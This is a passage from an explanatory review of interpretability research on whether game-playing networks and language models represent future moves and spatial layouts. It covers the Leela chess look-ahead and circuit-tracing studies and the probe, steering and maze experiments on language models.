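They attribute the change to a learned preference for safe play. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To test this, they calculated a direction in the activations that makes the policy favour moves reducing the opponent's threats. Steering against this direction after layer 13 recovered the solution in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

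This supports their explanation, but in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before the edit. Attacking moves are often correct in puzzles, so making the network more aggressive will produce some right answers even if it had not already computed them.

The training objective doesn't explain the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded that move. They suggest that playing safe makes sense in most of the training games, and that the network also does it in rare positions where it fails. A future move can thus be decodable and affect the probabilities without determining which move the network plays.

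### Tracing a move through the whole network

Jenner and colleagues examined squares and attention heads that they had reason to think mattered. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead decomposed every layer of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They are a different team from the Lin and colleagues who studied Othello-GPT.

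For each MLP block, they trained a substitute that takes the block's input *x* and approximates its output *ŷ* from a few active features:

*z* = TopK(W*x* + *b*)

*ŷ* = D*z* + *c*

TopK keeps the 30 largest values at each square and sets the rest to zero. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this substitute imitates a step of the network's computation, and a similar substitute replaces the attention heads in each layer. To trace a move, the researchers switched off each active feature in turn and kept those whose removal changed the move's probability most. They linked two features if switching off one substantially changed the other.

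When the researchers traced the knight sacrifice on g6 in BT4, they found features for a rook attack at h4 and a later feature that carried this information to g6. This matches the earlier account, but in a second network and with a method that did not assume that future squares matter. It is only one example, though. The researchers also report that each substitute reproduces more than 60% of the variation in the original output, so the substitutes could still miss a substantial part of it.

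Their most detailed example is a mistake. White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 slightly prefers to capture on g7 with a pawn. The preference depends on White's own pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the checkmate:

| Move | Original position | Pawn on g2 removed from the board | Feature for the g2 pawn switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
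| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues trace the hesitation to features for the safety of White's queen and king. Checkmate ends the game, so these features should not affect a network that has represented the position after the queen's capture and identified it as checkmate. Here BT4 seems to add up factors for and against each move. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of puzzles with a checkmate in one.

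The researchers also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network was confident. They conclude that BT4 evaluates candidate moves in parallel. But separate features don't show that the network calculates what would follow each move. The policy output scores each move using the squares where it starts and ends, which already favors separate features for different moves.

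### How the choice of puzzles affects the conclusion

The 22,500 puzzles are about 2.5% of the original set, so we can learn little from them about how Leela chooses most of its moves. Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where look-ahead was especially likely, and they do not claim to explain how Leela chooses moves in general.

The selection also favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%, where removing the crucial attention weight in L12H12 even had less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The evidence for this mechanism therefore comes mostly from puzzles with sacrifices.

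The filtering doesn't make the effects artificial, because the filters used only the two networks' outputs and the researchers did not adjust the filters to improve the internal results. The effects also don't require a correct final answer, since they appear in the forgotten puzzles, which an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong.

The selection of changes is a greater limitation. The researchers kept only changes that made Leela abandon the winning move, so every experiment used a change already known to affect the network's choice. To measure how reliably Leela checks a line, one would need to try every small change that spoils a combination and count how often Leela still plays the sacrifice.

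### Search or recognition of patterns

A network could learn from many games the pattern of giving up a knight on g6 to open a line for the rook. It might detect that the knight can reach g6, that a pawn must capture it, that the rook can reach h4 and that nothing else blocks the way to the king. Such a network would need information from h4, so patching that square would hurt its performance. An attention head might also connect h4 to g6, and a probe could learn where the rook goes.

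A network that searched would instead apply the knight move and the capture to produce a new board, then work out what the rook could do there. The main results fit either account, and Cruz acknowledges that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Filtering out puzzles that the small network can solve doesn't distinguish them either, because Leela has about 109 million parameters, compared with the small network's 390,000, and could store far more patterns.

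The evidence so far is that probes can predict where a piece will land, but not what will stand on all 64 squares afterwards. Black's reply opens the line for the rook, yet patching the squares of such replies had no large separate effect, even though Cruz's probes could often identify them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

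BT4's accuracy falls from 99.6% for checkmate in one to 70.7% for checkmate in five. A search of limited depth would produce such a decline, but so would stored patterns if long combinations are rarer in the training data. The decline alone therefore doesn't show which of the two the network uses.

A more direct test would be to train probes to decode the board two moves ahead, and score them only on squares that will have changed. The baseline would be the best prediction from the present board. If the probes beat it, researchers could edit the network's representation of the future board, for example by putting Black's pawn back on h7, where it would block the rook. A network that relies on this representation should then stop playing the knight sacrifice, while its representation of the present board stays the same.

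To test whether the process is general, Cruz proposes trying slightly modified versions of chess. One could teach Leela a new way for a piece to move, using only positions where that move wins immediately, and then test it on puzzles where the new move is the third in the sequence. A network that applies moves to an internal board should be able to solve these puzzles, whereas one that relies on stored combinations would first need examples of combinations that include the new move.

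## Layouts and mazes described to a language model in its prompt

Leela and Othello-GPT each learned a single game with fixed rules. A general language model may instead be given a few sentences about a room, or a list of passages in a maze, and asked questions about a layout that is new to it. Unlike the location of a well-known city, which might be stored in the model's weights, a new layout can't be, so the model has to build any map from the prompt.

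### Why a described layout is harder to test

Suppose a prompt describes a cup above a table, with a book to the cup's left. Unlike a list of Othello moves, which determines the contents of every square, this description doesn't specify the distances, and "left" depends on where the viewer stands. The researcher has to choose one layout as the correct answer, and a probe may fail because the model represents a different layout that also fits the description.

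When a prompt contains the word "above", a probe that reads "above" from the activations may have found the word rather than a position. This problem did not arise with the disc on D5, because the list of moves never stated its colour. Researchers can check for it by testing the probe on different wording. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), researchers trained probes on controlled sentences about layouts and tested them on more natural ones in English, French, Italian and Spanish. The probes did much better than chance and an untrained baseline, so they were not just detecting one fixed phrase.

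Answers are hard to interpret too, because a model can fail by misreading the prompt, by planning badly or by replying in the wrong format. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, both released in 2024, on multiple-choice puzzles. One kind of puzzle gives a starting position and a series of movements, and the model has to say where they end. These are the results in English, with the R² of a linear probe for the final coordinates at its best layer:

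| Model | Probe R² | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.17 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.40 | 62.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 2.0% |

The probe decoded the coordinates about equally well from Llama and the instruction-tuned Qwen, but Llama's answers were almost always wrong. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score far above Llama's 2%, so Llama probably failed to answer in the expected form. The coordinates were barely decodable from the base version of Qwen, yet it got more than half the answers right. Even the best of these R² values is low compared with the 0.99 for the taxi network.

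### Object positions in a small language model

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of three-dimensional space in the 2024 model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They generated sentences about 61 objects and six spatial relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind), and saved the activation at the last token before the full stop. Linear probes identified the relation from these activations almost perfectly, and nonlinear probes did no better. Because each sentence states the relation, this result alone is weak evidence of a map.

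The arrangement of the probes' directions is more informative. If the model used a single space, "above" and "below" would point in opposite directions, the three pairs would lie at right angles, and the direction for "above and to the left" would be the sum of those for "above" and "left". Tehenan and colleagues found a three-dimensional subspace that contained nearly all the variation among the directions. For the four diagonals that combine a vertical and a horizontal relation, the sums at layer 24 differed from the diagonals' own directions by an average of 6 degrees within this subspace, compared with 67 degrees in the full activation. When the researchers included depth, the errors within the subspace ranged from 4 to 34 degrees.

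Objects also had roughly consistent positions in this subspace. The researchers projected the objects' activations onto a plane within it and clustered them by similarity, without using the labels. The clusters matched the stated positions with a purity of 77.5%.

To test whether the model uses the subspace, they asked it to name the direction of the object and added the vector for one relation to the residual stream at the last token before the answer. An edit succeeded if the model named the direction they had added. The table compares the success rates, from 100 tests per relation, with how far each pair was from being exact opposites at layer 24, where 0 degrees means exactly opposite and 90 degrees means perpendicular.

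| Pair | Angle, full activation | Angle, subspace | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above / below | 63° | 12° | 100% / 100% |
| Left / right | 15° | 5° | 100% / 79% |
| In front / behind | 84° | 6° | 62% / 5% |

Steering succeeded 74.3% of the time overall, but it almost always failed for "behind". If "in front" and "behind" were two ends of one axis that the model uses, pushing the activation either way should work about equally well. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because the phrase spans several tokens. That doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did much worse, or why "to the left of" worked every time.

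The geometry of the subspace did not predict these failures either, since "in front" and "behind" are closer to exact opposites there than "above" and "below". In the full activation, "in front" and "behind" are hardly opposed, which is some warning of the failures. But "above" and "below" are also far from opposite in the full activation, and every vertical edit worked. The results support the claim that some directions can control answers about height and, less evenly, about left and right, but not that the model has a single space with three equally usable axes.

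This test is also easy to pass, because a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would succeed without moving anything in an internal layout. An Othello edit has to produce a particular list of legal moves, which is much harder to do by accident. A comparable test here would move the cup below the table and then ask where the book is relative to the table. If the model places the book level with the cup, the book should move down too, even though the edit targeted only the cup.

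### A map or a set of links

A model could also answer questions about a layout without any coordinates, by storing each stated relation separately and combining them as needed. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found evidence of this in 11 open models from 2024 and 2025, drawn from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families and ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Models above about 10 billion parameters could infer relations that the prompt left unstated. The tasks concerned family trees, orderings such as age, and other relations rather than rooms, but the problem has the same form, in which the prompt states two relations among three items and the question may ask about a third relation.

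In one experiment, one prompt described Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and a second described Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those at Eve's name in the second prompt. The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter. If the activations from the second prompt had stored "has mother Daisy", the model would have treated Daisy as Eve's mother.

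This suggests that the activation combines a name with a role that doesn't depend on the name. Qin and colleagues propose that the two parts simply add:

activation(name, role) ≈ vector for the name + vector for the role.

If names and roles combine by addition, the difference between two roles should be the same whoever fills them. The researchers subtracted a model's activations for a person in one role from its activations for the same person in another, and used the difference to swap the roles of two other people. They conclude that names and roles combine by addition across models and tasks.

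For inferences that need more than one step, the models mostly stored pairwise links and combined them when a question required it, instead of working out global coordinates in advance. If they treat layouts the same way, a model that reads "the cup is left of the book, and the book is left of the lamp" would store two links and work out how the cup relates to the lamp only when asked. A probe for coordinates could then score badly on a model that answers correctly. The experiments didn't include rooms or mazes, though, so a model might still use coordinates for those.

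### A grid the model represents but barely uses

Conversely, in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that some models made little use of a grid they had just encountered, even though their activations resembled it. They used a task that Core Francisco Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher assigns unrelated words to the squares of a 4×4 or 5×5 grid, starts at one square and moves repeatedly to a random neighbour, writing down each word. The prompt contains only this list of words. For comparison, Lepori and colleagues also arranged 16 or 25 words in a line and listed random pairs of neighbours.

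One of their measures is the correlation between how far apart two words' average activations are and how many steps separate the words on the grid. This correlation generally rose as the walk got longer in the open models they tested, which were Gemma 3 (2025) with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 (2024) with 13 billion.

They then asked the models for a valid next word in two ways. When they placed the walk at the start of the model's own reply, so that it only had to continue, the models reliably chose a neighbour. When they placed it in the user's message, so that the model had to begin a new reply, the models did poorly. The activations resembled the grid just as well in the second condition, if anything slightly better, so a worse representation can't explain the worse answers.

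A model may be able to continue the walk without a map. Any word that has followed "apple" earlier in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so the model can succeed by recalling such pairs. The grid pattern in the activations could also be a by-product of attention. If an attention head copies part of the previous word's vector to the current position, each word's average activation becomes mixed with those of its neighbours. Neighbouring words then have similar average activations even if no later layer uses the layout.

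A second task was meant to require using the layout. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The walk doesn't show which way is down, but the examples determine it. The open models did poorly in most versions of the task. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for one-step and two-step rules on the 4×4 grid.

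Even 40% is only slightly better than simple guessing strategies would score. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour would score 33%. For the two-step rule, a neighbour is never right, but the model could rule out words already used. Only eight pairs of squares on a 4×4 grid fit that rule, and together they use each of the 16 words once. The prompt shows six of the pairs and the first word of another, which leaves three words. Choosing one of these at random would also score 33%.

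When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. In the original task, the words' activations resembled the grid less in the examples than in the walk, so the models seem not to have carried the layout over to the examples, where the task required it.

Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to four models from 2025 that can write out their reasoning before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given the coordinates, the two Gemini models were almost perfect. Telling the models the size of the grid and the general form of the rule reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

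Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its scores, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised its scores substantially. The researchers couldn't inspect the activations of these four models, so it is unclear whether the models failed to infer the grid or inferred it but failed to use it. The scores describe models from 2025 and don't set a limit on later ones.

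### The same maze in two formats

If a model builds an internal map of a maze, it should solve the maze about equally well however the prompt presents it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, using 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9. They are not the Li and colleagues who trained Othello-GPT. One prompt format lists the passages as pairs of coordinates, much like the input to the specialised maze networks. The other draws the maze in rows of characters, with symbols for walls, open squares, the start and the end. In both cases, the model answers with a list of coordinates.

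They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from 2025, and DeepSeek-Chat, a name that DeepSeek has used for successive models. These are the results when the prompt told the model to reason step by step but gave no solved examples:

| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, characters | 9×9, list | 9×9, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |
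| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |

Three of the four models did much better with the list, but this advantage depended on the instructions. Without the request to reason step by step, Gemini solved only 8% of the 5×5 mazes from the list, compared with 34% from the characters. It seems to have been able to search a list of passages well by writing out the steps, but did so only when told to reason.

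The list gives the coordinates needed for the answer, but with the character grid, the model must first count rows and columns to find them. All four models scored between 26% and 34% on the 5×5 character grids, a surprisingly narrow range for such different models. They may all have made the same error in converting characters to coordinates, such as swapping the row and column.

The scoring is also strict. The mazes contain loops, so several routes can be valid, but only a path identical to the stored answer counts as correct. Strict scoring can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini scored 86% on the same mazes in list form.

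*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 on following directions around squares and rings of objects. The model was more accurate when the prompt introduced the objects one step at a time than when it listed the whole map first.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models don't build robust spatial world models, but they acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that a model might represent the maze without using that representation consistently. A high score wouldn't prove that a model holds the maze in its activations, because a model that writes out its search can track visited squares in the text.

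The same ambiguity affects Li and colleagues' test of whether models reuse earlier work. They asked four questions about distances in one maze, the last identical to the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini worked out the answer again from scratch, while Claude sometimes referred to its earlier analysis. Li and colleagues take recalculation as a sign that a model doesn't accumulate spatial knowledge. But a model could recalculate a distance from a good map, or copy its earlier answer without having one.

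Changing the layout partway through a task is a more direct behavioural test. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) interrupts text-only language models while they draw pictures through written commands. It adds the model's own next command, either unchanged or with the shape moved, and lets the model continue. If the model keeps track of the picture, its later shapes should take the move into account. Because this test changes the text rather than the activations, it constrains explanations of the model's behaviour but not of its internal mechanism, as the paper acknowledges.
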